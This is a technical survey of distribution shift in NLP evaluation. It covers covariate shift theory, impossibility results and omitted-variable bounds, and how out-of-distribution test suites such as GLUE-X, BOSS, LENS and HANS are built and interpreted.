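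If p(x) carries information about p(y|x) only when the label comes first, extra unlabelled text should help a model mainly on those tasks. Jin and colleagues collected published results and found an average gain of 1.70 points on 50 such tasks and 0.04 points on 55 tasks where the text comes first. By the same argument, domain adaptation, in which a model trained on one domain gets a small amount of labelled data from another, should help more when the text comes first. They found average gains of 5.18 points in 22 such cases and 1.26 points in 11 cases where the label comes first.

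The adaptation result is weaker evidence than it looks because labels from the new domain can help even if p(y|x) has changed, the two groups contain different tasks, and the standard deviation in the first group was 6.57 points. Jin and colleagues also mention selection bias and uneven research effort. They tested the assumption behind the argument on six sets of translations. The assumption implies that describing the original and then the translation should take fewer bits than describing them in the reverse order. This held for five sets, but not for French into English.

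How much a change in the share of satisfied customers affects p(y|x) depends on how ambiguous the reviews are. If a review leaves no doubt about the writer's opinion, p(y|x) is close to 0 or 1 whatever the share. The effect also depends on whose judgement the label records. If a third person reads the reviews and marks how positive they sound, the text comes before the label, which makes the covariate shift assumption more plausible.

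### Why covariate shift alone does not make adaptation possible

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a learner given labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs may have no way to find the right answers for those inputs, even if p(y|x) is identical in both datasets.

Their simplest example puts the inputs on a line at small, equal steps. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the test inputs are the even-numbered points, all with label 1. This is a covariate shift, since no point has two labels. The two sets of inputs are very similar, because any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each. A cutoff rule, which assigns 1 below some point and 0 above it, can label either set perfectly on its own. But any cutoff rule that fits the training data assigns 0 almost everywhere and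 gets nearly every test input wrong.

The theorems concern three conditions:

- The two input distributions are close, in the sense that the kind of rule the learner uses can hardly tell them apart.
- Some single rule of that kind has low error on both datasets.
- The shift is a covariate shift.

Earlier work had shown that closeness and a good shared rule are enough together. Covariate shift adds nothing when both hold, and it is not enough when combined with only one of them. The proof uses two labellings that agree on all the training inputs and give opposite labels to all the test inputs. Any algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so its two test error rates add up to 100%. For at least one of the labellings, it therefore has at least an even chance of an error rate of 50% or more.

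Importance weights do not solve the problem. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and all the test inputs lie above 0.9. Ordinary training of a classifier with a single cutoff puts the cutoff at 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of the training data but predicts 0 for every test input. Weighted training counts only the examples above 0.9 and predicts 1. Weighting therefore raises test accuracy from 0% to 100% if the test labels are 1, and lowers it from 100% to 0% if they are 0. Ben-David and colleagues interleave the training and test points above 0.9, so that both cases are covariate shifts and the learner cannot distinguish them.

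In these examples the training data never contain the test points. Formal shared support would not help much because, as Ben-David and colleagues note, the missing points could have a tiny probability in training and a sample of ordinary size would still miss them. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) found that even under strong assumptions, the total sample needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of it can be unlabelled test inputs. The number of possible sentences is practically unlimited.

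OOD tests in NLP usually come with labels, so researchers can measure the error directly. The theorems matter for how researchers interpret a low score. If a learner fails on the even-numbered points, a better algorithm could not have been sure of succeeding. To treat a low OOD score as a failure to learn the task, researchers need some reason to think the training data favoured a rule that also covers the test inputs.

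### Text generation

Covariate shift fits text generation badly. A language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so a corpus supplies both the inputs and the correct outputs. The probability of a whole text is

p(w₁, …, w_n) = Π_t p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}).

If two corpora had the same distribution of next words after every possible beginning, including the empty one, they would have the same distribution over texts. Any difference between them must therefore appear somewhere in p(y|x), the probability of the next word y given the preceding text x. For instance, "adjourned" is more likely to follow "The court was" in legal reports than in tennis reports. Hupkes and colleagues accordingly give language modelling as a case where full shift can occur.

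The assumption is more plausible for ratings of generated text, where the input is a prompt with a response and the label is a person's rating. A new model changes which responses occur, but the same response should get the same rating whichever model wrote it. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses this setup to estimate people's ratings of a new model from their ratings of an older one.

The difficulty here is shared support. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words, so small differences compound. If the new model gives each word of an old response 5% less probability than the old model did, the importance weight of a 200-word response is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. When almost all the weights are this small, the estimate depends mostly on the few large ones.

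Xiang and colleagues instead convert each prompt and response into a vector that reflects its meaning, and give more weight to old responses that lie close to the new ones. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two models, their estimate of GPT-4's win rate was off by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.088 for a method based on density ratios. Both methods used the human votes to correct the verdicts of the same automatic judges. On another benchmark the advantage was less certain, because their error averaged 0.103 with a standard deviation of 0.077, compared with 0.125 and 0.003 for the density-ratio method. Their method relies less on overlap between the old and new responses, but it works only if the judges' errors depend on what the vector captures.

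### What the model's representation leaves out

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes a widely used alternative to importance weights, which is to learn features that predict the label and have similar distributions in the training and test data. But a representation can make two datasets look similar by dropping information needed to predict the label. If it discards all mention of the product, software and mascara reviews look more alike, but "it doesn't run" could then be a complaint about software or praise for mascara, even in a review that names the product.

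Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, treat the information lost when a text is represented and the influence of facts outside the text as one problem. The observed variables are h(X), the representation of the text X. The omitted variables are external facts Z, such as attributes of the people who wrote or labelled the text, and anything in X that h(X) does not preserve. Lin et al. assume that covariate shift and shared support hold once X and Z are both known.

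Let P be the training distribution, Q the test distribution and ℓ the model's loss on an example. With every variable available, the expected test loss is

L = E_Q[g(X, Z)] + E_P[α(X, Z) (ℓ − g(X, Z))],

where g predicts the loss from X and Z, and α is the importance weight. The first term averages the predicted loss over unlabelled test inputs, and the second uses labelled training examples to correct the errors in g. The estimate is *doubly robust*, which means that it is right if either g or α is right. If g is right, the correction averages zero. If α is right, the correction cancels whatever error g makes.

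In practice, researchers have to compute both functions from h(X) alone. Call these versions g_s and α_s. The resulting error in the estimate is the *omitted variable bias*, and it satisfies

|bias|² ≤ ρ² C_Y² C_D² σ² ν².

| Symbol | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| σ² | E_P[(ℓ − g_s)²] | How far the actual loss is from the loss predicted from h(X) |
| ν² | E_P[α_s²] | How different the datasets look in the representation; 1 if they look identical |
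| C_Y² | E_P[(g − g_s)²] / σ² | The share of σ² that the omitted variables would explain |
| C_D² | (E_P[α²] − ν²) / ν² | How much the omitted variables would increase the average squared weight, relative to ν² |
| ρ | Correlation of g − g_s with α − α_s | Whether the omitted variables raise the loss on the same examples whose weight they raise |

Researchers can estimate σ and ν from data but must assume values for the other three. (Lin and colleagues define ρ as a squared correlation, but the bound squares ρ again, so it needs the plain correlation.)

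In the example of the reviews that read "it doesn't run", the text is always the same, so all weights based on it equal 1, ν is 1, and the estimated test error of the classifier that always answers "negative" is its training error of 10%. The standard deviation of the loss is σ = √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The product category would explain the errors completely, so C_Y is 1. It would also change the weights to 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 for software and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for mascara. Their average square is 6.44, so C_D = √5.44 = 2.33. Since the errors fall exactly where the weight is high, ρ is 1. The bound is then 2.33 × 0.3 = 0.7, which equals the actual bias, since the true test error is 80%, 70 points above the estimate. If the product category affected only the errors or only the weights, there would be no bias.

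Lin and colleagues first applied the bound to GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and on two altered versions of it. One version changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the logic needed for a solution. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both versions, but less so for the surface changes. They estimated weights and expected losses using several representations, from simple word lists to BERT and GPT-4.1 itself. The omitted variables were much stronger on the problems with altered logic, and GPT-4.1's representation was the least affected. Most of the other representations gave a ν² close to 1, the value for identical datasets, so they largely failed to capture the difference in logic. A low ν² can therefore mean either that two datasets are similar or that the representation does not capture how they differ.

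They then trained models to minimise the worst-case loss, which is the doubly robust estimate plus ρC_YC_Dσν. In 100 runs on Amazon reviews, they generated the labels from ten known word features and hid some of these from the model. The stronger the hidden features were, the more the method improved on ordinary doubly robust training. Two other experiments used real labels. The first used EmoBank, where readers rated how positive a sentence was, and the training and test data differed in how positive the writers had meant to be. The gain was largest when the assumed value of ρC_YC_D was about 0.8. The second trained hate speech models on Reddit comments and tested them on Gab comments, and the best value was about 0.06. Larger values eventually reduced performance in both experiments.

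Lin and colleagues infer that the model cannot detect much of the shift in EmoBank but can detect most of the shift between Reddit and Gab. This is plausible because sentences only partly reveal their writers' intentions, and the Reddit comments came from communities whose users were expected to resemble Gab's. But the two experiments used different representations, so the contrast may partly reflect the information each representation lost.

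### Selectively observed labels

Sometimes the training labels are themselves incomplete. A lender learns whether approved borrowers repay but not whether rejected ones would have done so, and a website may have labels only for comments that users reported to its moderators. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to estimate test performance when such *selective labels* occur together with covariate shift. Their formula for the test loss is

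E_train[(p_test(x) / p_train(x)) × (D / π(x)) × ℓ],

where D is 1 if the label is observed and 0 otherwise, and π(x) is the probability of observing it for input x. If a kind of comment is three times as common in the test data and moderators review a tenth of such comments, each reviewed one gets a weight of 3 × 10 = 30.

The formula needs four assumptions. Among inputs with the same x, whether a label is observed must not depend on the label. The shift must be a covariate shift, every kind of input must have some chance of getting a label, and the importance weights must have an upper limit. The available data are enough to partly test whether every kind of input can get a label, but not to directly test the first two assumptions.

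Ulichney and Coston tested a doubly robust version on intensive-care records, with simulated outcomes so they knew the true error. They trained a model on one hospital's patients and estimated its error at three hospitals with different patients. Their estimator had the least bias, while methods that corrected for only one of the two problems could be misleading. In separate synthetic tests, they violated the assumptions one at a time. Their estimator performed fairly well when some labels became very rare or some weights very large. When a hidden variable affected both the outcome and the chance of observing it, or when p(y|x) changed, every estimator became more biased as the violation grew. None of these tests used text, but the reported comments could easily have the same hidden-variable problem if users report them for reasons that the text does not show.

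### What remains when a premise fails

When a label depends on something outside the text, covariate shift may still hold for the text and that variable together. If researchers have recorded the variable, they can add it to the input. Otherwise they can use a bound like that of Lin and colleagues to see how strong the variable would have to be to explain a gap between predicted and actual performance.

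When the training and OOD test sets follow different labelling conventions, a model may score lower on the OOD set only because it follows the training set's convention. Researchers can check this by relabelling the OOD set, or a random sample of it, under the training set's guidelines. If a model scores 90% on the ID test set and 80% on the OOD one, and relabelling changes 6% of the OOD labels, the difference in convention can account for at most 6 of the 10 points.

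Without shared support, a labelled test set still gives a valid measure of performance on its own distribution, because averaging the loss over test examples does not use the training data. But researchers can no longer estimate that performance from training examples.

If the representation loses information needed to determine the label, estimates based on it become unreliable, but the test remains fair. For example, a model that ignores word order will mislabel some pairs in which the actor and the judge swap roles, and its low score on those pairs correctly reflects this limitation.

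## How shifted test sets are built and how far they have shifted

Researchers can get a shifted test set by finding text that already differs from the training data, splitting one collection by some criterion, or writing new examples. Hupkes and colleagues describe all three methods with a single scheme, which makes it easier to see what kind of shift each can produce.

### Dividing data by a property

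The scheme starts from a *base distribution* p(x, y, τ) that covers all the data in an experiment. The extra variable τ (tau) is a property of each example, such as its length, its date or its source. A rule f assigns "true" or "false" to each value of τ, and the training and test distributions are

p_train(x, y) = p_base(x, y | f_train(τ) = true)

p_test(x, y) = p_base(x, y | f_test(τ) = true).

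To test whether a translation system handles long sentences, a researcher could let τ be the number of words in a sentence, with f_train true for up to 20 words and f_test true for more than 20. The property doesn't have to be visible in the text; the date a text was written, for example, often isn't. It can also depend on the model, as when τ is how early in training the model learned an example.

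Whether a split produces a covariate shift depends on τ, the property used to split the data. Splitting by sentence length produces one, because length depends only on the input. But if one set contains sentences of at most 20 words and the other contains only longer ones, the two have no shared support, so importance weights can't be used to predict the test score.

Splitting data by date can produce a concept shift. The question "Who is the president of the United States?" may occur in both an old and a new dataset and have a different correct answer in each. The two datasets may well have shared support, but p(y|x) has changed.

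### Four sources of shift

Hupkes and colleagues distinguish four sources of shift by how much of this setup the researchers control.

| Source of the shift | What the researchers control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Neither the data nor the dividing line | A translation system learns from edited text and is tested on posts from an internet platform |
| Split natural data | The dividing line | The longest sentences of a translation corpus all go into the test set |
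| Generated on one side | The data on one side, usually the test side | HANS, a challenge dataset for models trained on MNLI |
| Fully generated | The data and the dividing line | Some words occur only as subjects in training and as objects in testing |

The last example is *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), a synthetic dataset in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas that represent their meaning. In training, the word "hedgehog" appears only as a subject. Some test sentences use it as an object, and a model that has learned how objects work from other nouns should be able to handle them. Because Kim and Linzen generated all the sentences, they could guarantee that the tested combinations of word and role never occurred in training.

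Nobody can give such a guarantee for a natural shift, where many things change at once. Internet posts differ from edited text in topic, spelling, length and formality, so when translation quality drops, we can't tell which difference caused it. Still, people do want to translate internet posts, whereas hardly anyone needs to convert sentences into logical formulas. Hupkes and colleagues found that more than 20% of the studies with a practical motivation nevertheless used split natural data or fully generated data. They question how much we can learn from such studies about models in practical use, and they know of very few studies that compare results across the different sources.

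### Where the shift lies

A modern language model goes through several stages of training, so the shift can lie between different pairs of datasets. Hupkes and colleagues list five possibilities:

- between the training data and the test data of a model with a single training stage
- between the fine-tuning data and the test data
- between the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data, with an ordinary random split for the final test
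- between the pretraining data and the test data, with no fine-tuning on shifted data in between
- between several of these stages at once.

The same test set can be used to study different kinds of shift. Researchers who fine-tune BERT on MNLI and test it on HANS are studying a shift between fine-tuning and test data. If they instead prompt a large language model with the HANS sentences, any shift is between the pretraining text and HANS, and they may not know whether there is one.

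### Assumed shifts

To see which of these designs researchers use, Hupkes and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, for titles and abstracts containing "generalisation", "generalise" or their American spellings. They classified 619 experiments from 449 papers. Almost half of the studies used natural shifts, and 11% used fully generated data. The large majority considered covariate shift.

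Hupkes and colleagues counted a shift as *assumed* when a paper claimed to test generalisation but neither checked how the test data related to the training data nor relied on earlier work that had. One of their examples is BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Some of its tasks are meant to measure generalisation, but the training data of the models tested on them are not public. The share of assumed shifts rose over the five years to 2022, which they call a movement in the wrong direction. Most of these shifts were between pretraining and test data, and Hupkes and colleagues suspect that the rise is mainly due to the growing use of huge, often unpublished training corpora.

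The figures depend on the search terms. The search would miss a paper that used only the terms "robustness" or "transfer", and the reviewers suspect that they missed studies of fairness and of transfer between languages. The count for covariate shift also includes domain changes by default, even where nobody has checked the labels.

### GLUE-X

Fixing the training data and the list of test sets in advance makes OOD tests easier to compare. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this for eight tasks from the GLUE suite. Models are trained on the original GLUE data and tested on 15 other datasets, most of which already existed. For example, a model trained on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, is tested on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart. A model trained on matched MNLI is tested on mismatched MNLI, SNLI and SICK, another entailment dataset. The main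 requirement for a test set was that it used the same label types as the training set.

Yang and colleagues evaluated 21 models and found an average relative decrease in score of 20.05%. The best model, ELECTRA-large, scored 89.18 on GLUE and 74.62 on GLUE-X, a relative decrease of 16.33%, or 14.6 points.

Human annotators also took the same kind of test. They read instructions and a few examples from the original datasets, then labelled 1,000 examples from each of the new ones. Their average score fell by about 8%, from 87.10 to 80.14, perhaps because some of the new data is harder or follows slightly different labelling conventions. A model's drop on its own therefore overstates its weakness, and comparing it with the human drop is more informative.

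Nearly half of the 5.5-point gap between people and ELECTRA-large in the overall average comes from one task, CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. Its OOD test is a new collection called Grammar Test, on which people scored 58.98 and ELECTRA-large 37.85. These scores are Matthews correlations, where 0 is chance, rather than accuracies. On sentiment, the model scored higher than people, with 94.67 against 92.36.

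### How BOSS selects its datasets

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, objected that GLUE-X and similar collections choose datasets mainly by popularity. Some supposedly OOD test sets are then very similar to the training set, and others are too easy to show any weakness. Their own suite, BOSS, covers five tasks with one training dataset and three OOD test sets each. They selected the datasets in three steps:

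1. The training dataset should be large and varied, so that a model has a fair chance to learn the task from it.
2. The test sets should come from different sources, at most one per source, and have low similarity in meaning to the training set.
3. Among the remaining candidates, the ones that cause the largest drop in performance take priority.

To measure similarity in the second step, they used SimCSE, a neural network that converts a sentence into a vector so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. They averaged the vectors e(x) of all n texts in a dataset D to get its centre,

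c(D) = (1/n) Σ e(xᵢ),

and took the cosine of the angle between the centres of two datasets, multiplied by 100. SST and IMDb, a common pair in earlier OOD tests, scored 84.62. That is unsurprising, since both consist of film reviews.

For sentiment analysis, Yuan and colleagues chose Amazon reviews as the training data because they cover 29 kinds of product. They fine-tuned T5-large, a pretrained model, on these reviews and tested it on all the candidate datasets.

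| Test set | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (ID) | 100 | 90.9 |
| DSC, product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6 |
| DynaSent, partly written to fool models | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Yelp, business reviews | 49.2 | 89.3 |
| IMDb, film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7 |
| SST, film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2 |
| SemEval, tweets | 24.7 | 49.9 |

Similarity is a poor guide to accuracy here. IMDb is much less similar to Amazon than DynaSent is, yet the model was more accurate on IMDb than on Amazon itself. One likely reason is that IMDb and DSC have no neutral reviews, which are probably the hardest class to tell from the others. The similarity measure also compares only the centres of two datasets, so a narrow dataset and a varied one can look alike if their centres coincide. Because it uses only the texts, it can't detect a change in how people labelled them.

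DynaSent, SemEval and SST became the OOD test sets. In the third step, Yuan and colleagues favoured datasets on which a fine-tuned model did badly. This makes the suite demanding, but it also means that the average drop on BOSS does not estimate the drop on a typical new dataset. The step can also favour datasets with wrong labels or a different labelling convention, such as a different boundary between mildly positive and neutral, because these lower a model's score.

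The following scores, now of historical interest, compare small models fine-tuned on the training dataset with GPT-3.5 Turbo prompted with a few examples from the same dataset.

| Task | Dataset | Fine-tuned model (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon (ID) | 90.9 | 87.8 |
| | DynaSent | 47.4 | 77.2 |
| | SemEval | 49.9 | 65.3 |
| | SST | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| NLI | MNLI (ID) | 89.4 | 68.1 |
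| | ANLI | 36.2 | 49.5 |
| | ContractNLI | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| | WANLI | 63.3 | 49.5 |

The fine-tuned models were better on the data they had trained on, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was better on most of the other datasets. WANLI is an exception, possibly because its creators generated it from patterns they had found in MNLI. Yuan and colleagues tried five methods meant to make fine-tuned models more robust, but none was consistently better than ordinary fine-tuning.

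### Leaving out one dataset at a time

BOSS has one training dataset for each task. Where many datasets exist for the same task, researchers can instead train on all but one, test on the one they left out, and repeat this until each dataset has been left out once. In the scheme above, τ is the dataset an example came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used this *leave-one-dataset-out* method to test classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for dangerous information or instructions hidden in an email to hijack an AI assistant.

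Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The main classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, that took as input the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B as it processed each prompt. Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

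The AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which divides the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each in turn. It fell to 0.912 when whole datasets were left out, which means the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin repeated the comparison with three other language models, and the gap in AUC across all four ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

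Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, such as emails from the energy company Enron. A classifier can therefore label an Enron email correctly by recognising its source, without learning to detect attacks. The information needed for this shortcut is available, since another classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 89.1% accuracy from the same activations and with 96.6% accuracy from features derived from a different layer.

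Mixed datasets also contribute to the gap, not just these one-sided ones. On jayavibhav, which is half malicious, accuracy fell from 94.5% on the dataset's own test split to 69.1% when the classifier was trained without any of its data, though the two figures come from different samples of the dataset. On safeguard, another mixed dataset, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Fomin also removed 14 features that seemed to work as shortcuts, which changed the AUC by just 0.1 points. He does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

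There are at least two other possible causes. Leaving out a dataset may remove the only training examples of some type of attack. The pooled AUC may also make the loss look larger than it is, because it compares scores from different classifiers, one for each omitted dataset, and their scales may differ. If one classifier gives generally higher scores than another, some of its harmless prompts will rank above the other's malicious ones, even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. The best threshold did vary widely between the classifiers. Pooling is hard to avoid here, because AUC requires both harmless and malicious prompts, and 11 of the datasets have only one kind. Inconsistent scales are still a problem for anyone who has to choose a single threshold for a working detector.

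Linear classifiers like Fomin's can also work on the output of a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, most of them zero, ideally each matching one understandable concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether classifiers using these features generalise better under covariate shift, on eight shifted datasets including two from GLUE-X and three with the language changed. Logistic regression on the plain activations generalised better overall. Fomin found the same for Llama-3.1-8B but the opposite for Gemma-3-27B.

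### What is out-of-distribution for a pretrained model

In all these experiments, "in-distribution" refers to the data used to fine-tune a model or train a classifier, only a small part of what a pretrained model has learned from. Yuan and colleagues admit that it is unclear which of their datasets are OOD for large language models, because the test examples may have been in their pretraining data. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about ChatGPT, whose pretraining data are undisclosed.

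Some developers do publish their training data, and researchers can search it for test examples, usually by looking for *n-grams*, or runs of n consecutive words, that occur in both. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) notes that this method works on a large scale and finds exact or nearly exact copies, but can miss text with the same meaning in different words. For example, "The judge paid the actor" and "The actor was paid by the judge" have no run of three words in common. A test set with no copies is also not necessarily shifted, because new sentences can be of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as those in the training data.

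Yuan and colleagues regard a difference in time as the only confirmed shift for large language models, and they recommend test data published after the pretraining data were collected. Text that was really written after that point can't have been in the pretraining data, but it may not differ from those data in any way that matters. For example, a phone review from last week may read much like one from three years ago.

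Pretraining can undermine even a test as tightly controlled as COGS. Its training set never uses "hedgehog" as an object, but the web text used to pretrain a model probably contains many sentences in which someone sees or feeds a hedgehog. If the model handles the word correctly in the test, it may be relying on those sentences instead of combining a familiar noun with a familiar rule. *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) tested this with T5 by changing COGS in two ways to remove the advantage of words already known from pretraining. T5 did worse both times, and the paper concluded that earlier results for pretrained models had been too high.

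*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment and compared models with and without pretraining. It replaced the words in the test with ones absent from pretraining. The scores of pretrained models dropped sharply, while those of models without pretraining did not, so the new versions of the test are not harder in themselves. But losing an unfair advantage may not explain the whole drop. Every word is equally new to a model without pretraining, whereas a pretrained model has learned ordinary words in detail and the replacements not at all. It may therefore also do worse because the replacements are unlike anything it has learned to process. The original score is probably too high as a measure of the ability to recombine words, and the new one may be too low.

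### Shifts in what users ask

Another approach is to hold the pretraining constant, even if it is unknown. If two models start from the same pretrained model and differ only in the data used to fine-tune them, a difference in their performance must come from the fine-tuning. Seegmiller and Preum did this with real user prompts in a framework they call LENS.

Their prompts come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between the public and several OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They kept the first prompt and the first response of each English conversation, about 479,000 pairs, and divided them in three ways:

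- **By time.** They sorted the prompts by date into 12 equal groups, which they call months. A model learns from the earlier months and is tested on a later one. This gave 64 settings.
- **By user group.** They grouped users by when they first appeared and by how many prompts they sent per day. A model learns from one of eight groups and is tested on another, which gave 56 settings.
- **By region.** A model learns from prompts sent from one of nine places, such as California, Moscow or Tokyo, and is tested on another. This gave 72 settings.

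The 192 settings involve 27 different training sets. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each one, producing 81 models. For each setting they also fine-tuned a comparison model, the *oracle*, on prompts from the target month, group or region. Each training set had 10,000 prompts, or 5,000 for regions. Both models then answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie. Across the 192 settings and three pretrained models, this comes to 57,600 comparisons.

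### How MAUVE measures distance

Seegmiller and Preum measured the distance between training and test prompts mainly with MAUVE, a score that other researchers had developed to compare machine-written text with human text. It uses a language model to convert every prompt into a vector and groups the vectors into clusters. Each dataset is then described by the share of its prompts in each cluster. Call these two sets of shares P and Q. MAUVE compares both with mixtures of the two,

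R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q,

for all values of λ between 0 and 1. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R) = Σ P log(P/R), which is 0 if P and R are identical and grows as P puts more weight on clusters that are rare in R. Each λ gives one point on a curve,

(exp(−c KL(Q‖R_λ)), exp(−c KL(P‖R_λ))),

where c is a constant, usually 5. The score is the area under this curve. It is 1 for identical datasets and falls towards 0 as they grow apart.

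The scale is far from linear, and a score of 0.5 can describe two datasets that are mostly alike. Suppose two datasets have some of their prompts in shared clusters, in the same proportions, and the rest in clusters that occur in only one of them. With c = 5, the score is 0.50 if the shared clusters hold 80% of each dataset's prompts, 0.05 if they hold 40%, and 0.004 if the datasets share no clusters.

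Sampling noise also lowers the score slightly. Pairs of samples drawn at random from all the English prompts averaged 0.96, which is the natural baseline for the other results.

| Division | Average MAUVE | Lost to the oracle (%) | Won (%) | Tied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44 | 37 | 16 |
| User group | 0.61 | 87 | 2 | 9 |
| Region | 0.05 | 88 | 1 | 9 |

On average, prompts from different regions were by far the furthest apart, but some pairs differed from the average, such as Tokyo and California, which scored 0.54. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that dialect partly explains the shift, and imperfect filtering may also contribute. They had selected only English conversations, but one of the Paris prompts they show as typical of the shift is in French.

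### What the 73% loss means

The models were compared with an oracle, a model trained on the target data. Averaged over all settings, the judge preferred the oracle's answer on 73% of test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum describe this as a large performance drop with "73% average loss", but the figure doesn't measure how far accuracy fell or how many answers were bad. If the oracle's answers were only slightly better, but better almost every time, the loss rate would still be close to 100%.

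The effect of time was modest. Leaving out ties, the oracle won about 54.5% of the comparisons, where two equally good models would each win 50%. Its advantage tended to grow with the delay. For instance, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of its comparisons on prompts from month 7 and won about 30%. This matters to developers because they can choose a model based only on prompts they have already received.

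The results were very one-sided for user groups and regions, and model size made little difference. Across user groups, Llama3-8B lost 85% of the comparisons, Qwen2.5-7B lost 88% and Qwen2.5-14B lost 89%.

The distance between the prompts does not explain these differences well. Within a division, models usually lost more often on more distant data. A model trained on Tokyo prompts, for example, lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian ones, compared with 88% for regions in general. But models lost about twice as often across user groups as across time periods, even though the user groups were closer together. The user groups were also the closest on the other three measures that Seegmiller and Preum tried, which were overlap in wording, how typical the test prompts were of the training prompts, and how well a fine-tuned model predicted the new prompts.

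Part of the contrast probably comes from how the oracles were trained. For the division by time, the oracle trained on prompts from all months up to and including the target month. If the other model learned from months 0 to 2 and the target was month 5, half of the oracle's prompts also came from months 0 to 2, and only about a sixth from month 5. The two models had learned from similar data, so neither could have a great advantage. For user groups and regions, all of the oracle's training prompts came from the target group or region. The loss rates for time therefore can't be compared directly with those for user groups and regions.

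The oracles may also have benefited from training on near copies of the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates and kept the training and test prompts separate, but they noticed that heavy users often reused a template with small changes. In their examples, two prompts from Pennsylvania are both requests for a script about college sport, and two from Massachusetts are both requests for a "vividly detailed" story. If a few heavy users supplied many of a region's prompts, its oracle had been trained on requests very similar to those in the test set. That would be an advantage for a service with the same regular customers, but it would be weak evidence of how people in Pennsylvania differ from people in Massachusetts.

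Seegmiller and Preum call all three divisions covariate shifts. They measured the change in the prompts but did not show that the same prompt would get the same response in each part of the data. Since the responses came from several OpenAI models, p(y|x) may also have changed if, for example, users in one period or region relied more on a newer model. An oracle could then outperform the other model, even on prompts both had seen, partly because it had learned a different way of answering.

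## How a challenge dataset tests for a suspected shortcut

A drop in accuracy on reviews of another product or prompts from another region can have many causes. Researchers who suspect that the model relies on a particular shortcut can build a *challenge dataset*, a test set selected or written so that the shortcut gives wrong answers.

### The argument

The reasoning has four steps:

1. A shortcut gives the right answer on almost all the training data, so training does little to favour the intended rule over it.
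2. The shortcut and the intended rule disagree on some inputs.
3. On a test made only of those inputs, a model that follows the shortcut gets every answer wrong, and a model that follows the intended rule gets every answer right.
4. Low accuracy on that test is therefore evidence that the model follows the shortcut.

A real model may follow the shortcut on a share q of the test inputs and the intended rule on the rest, in which case its accuracy is 1 − q.

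In the fourth step, test designers infer from a model's low score that it uses the shortcut. This inference is stronger when a model without the shortcut would be unlikely to score low, so they try to make the examples easy in every other respect. They often add similar examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer, to check that the model can handle sentences of that kind.

### The design of HANS

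HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) tests for three shortcuts, which McCoy and colleagues call *heuristics*. A model using one of these heuristics predicts "entailment" when the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in a certain way.

| Heuristic | Answers "entailment" if the hypothesis is | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any arrangement of words from the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." → "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctor was paid by the actor." → "The doctor paid the actor." |
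| Subsequence | An unbroken run of words from the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." → "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The doctor near the actor danced." → "The actor danced." |
| Constituent | A complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran." → "The actor slept." | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." → "The artist slept." |

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap. McCoy and colleagues kept the three apart by making sure that no lexical-overlap hypothesis was also an unbroken run of words from its premise, and that no subsequence hypothesis was also a constituent.

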